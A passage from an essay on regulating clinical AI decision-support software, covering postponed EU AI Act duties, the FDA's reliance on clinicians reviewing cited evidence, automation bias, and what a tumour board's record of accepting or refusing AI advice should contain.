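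The main duties do not apply yet. Amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, in The National Law Review, reports the new dates.

### Whether clinicians will review what they see

The experiments give little support for American and European lawmakers' assumption that a clinician who can see the basis of a recommendation can catch its mistakes. Citations that only seemed supportive often misled dermatology physicians, and most physicians in the myeloma experiment could not describe a test they had just read about.

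The American test is whether the developer intends the software to let doctors review the basis for its recommendations, not whether they actually do. Supplying a full trial report therefore meets the legal condition even if no doctor reads it. The FDA recognizes automation bias and treats urgency as a reason to regulate, but in its examples of acceptable software it simply expects the doctor to have "sufficient time and training".

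The FDA says that some developers may need usability testing. Developers could include deliberately wrong recommendations in these tests, shown with the same sources and layout as the real ones, and count how many of them the clinicians reject. This would measure what the law is meant to achieve, and it would be fairly cheap because researchers already run similar vignette studies.

Until developers do this, the explanation may protect them better than it protects the doctor. If the software showed her a study that excluded patients like hers, the patient's lawyer can ask why she didn't read it. Not checking the study may be careless in a particular case, but a hospital that buys the software and allows five minutes per patient has made that failure likely and should share the responsibility.

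### What the team should record

A doctor or tumour board that receives unusual advice should write down its reasoning before anyone knows how the patient will do. For the bevacizumab case, a useful record would cover:

- the team's own plan before it saw the advice, with the time
- the exact recommendation, the version of the software and the patient data it received
- the standard treatment and the claim that was supposed to justify departing from it
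- who opened the source for that claim, and whether its patients resembled this one
- any known error rate for the system in similar cases
- the final decision, the reason for it and what the patient was told

An invented entry for a refusal might read: "Plan before AI: 15 mg/kg. AI advised 75 mg/kg, citing one study. Dr Lee read the study, which had 12 patients, none with kidney disease. Our patient has kidney disease. Advice refused. Scan in six weeks." This takes a minute or two to write once someone has read the study. Writing only "AI advice considered and rejected" would be quicker, but neither a jury nor a colleague could judge the decision from it.

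A team that follows the advice has departed from standard care, so it needs to record more. The entry should explain why the usual dose seemed worse for this patient. If the team's only reason is that the software recommended a different dose, it isn't ready to give that dose. The entry should also say how the team will watch for harm and what would make it stop, and show that the patient knew the treatment was unusual and agreed to it.

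No experiment has tested whether such a record changes a verdict. The mock jurors were more lenient towards a radiologist who had formed his own opinion first, and a timed entry would help prove that a doctor had done so. A record can also count against the doctor, for example by showing that she rejected a correct recommendation. But the software may well keep its own log of the advice, and without her note the log would show only that she disagreed.
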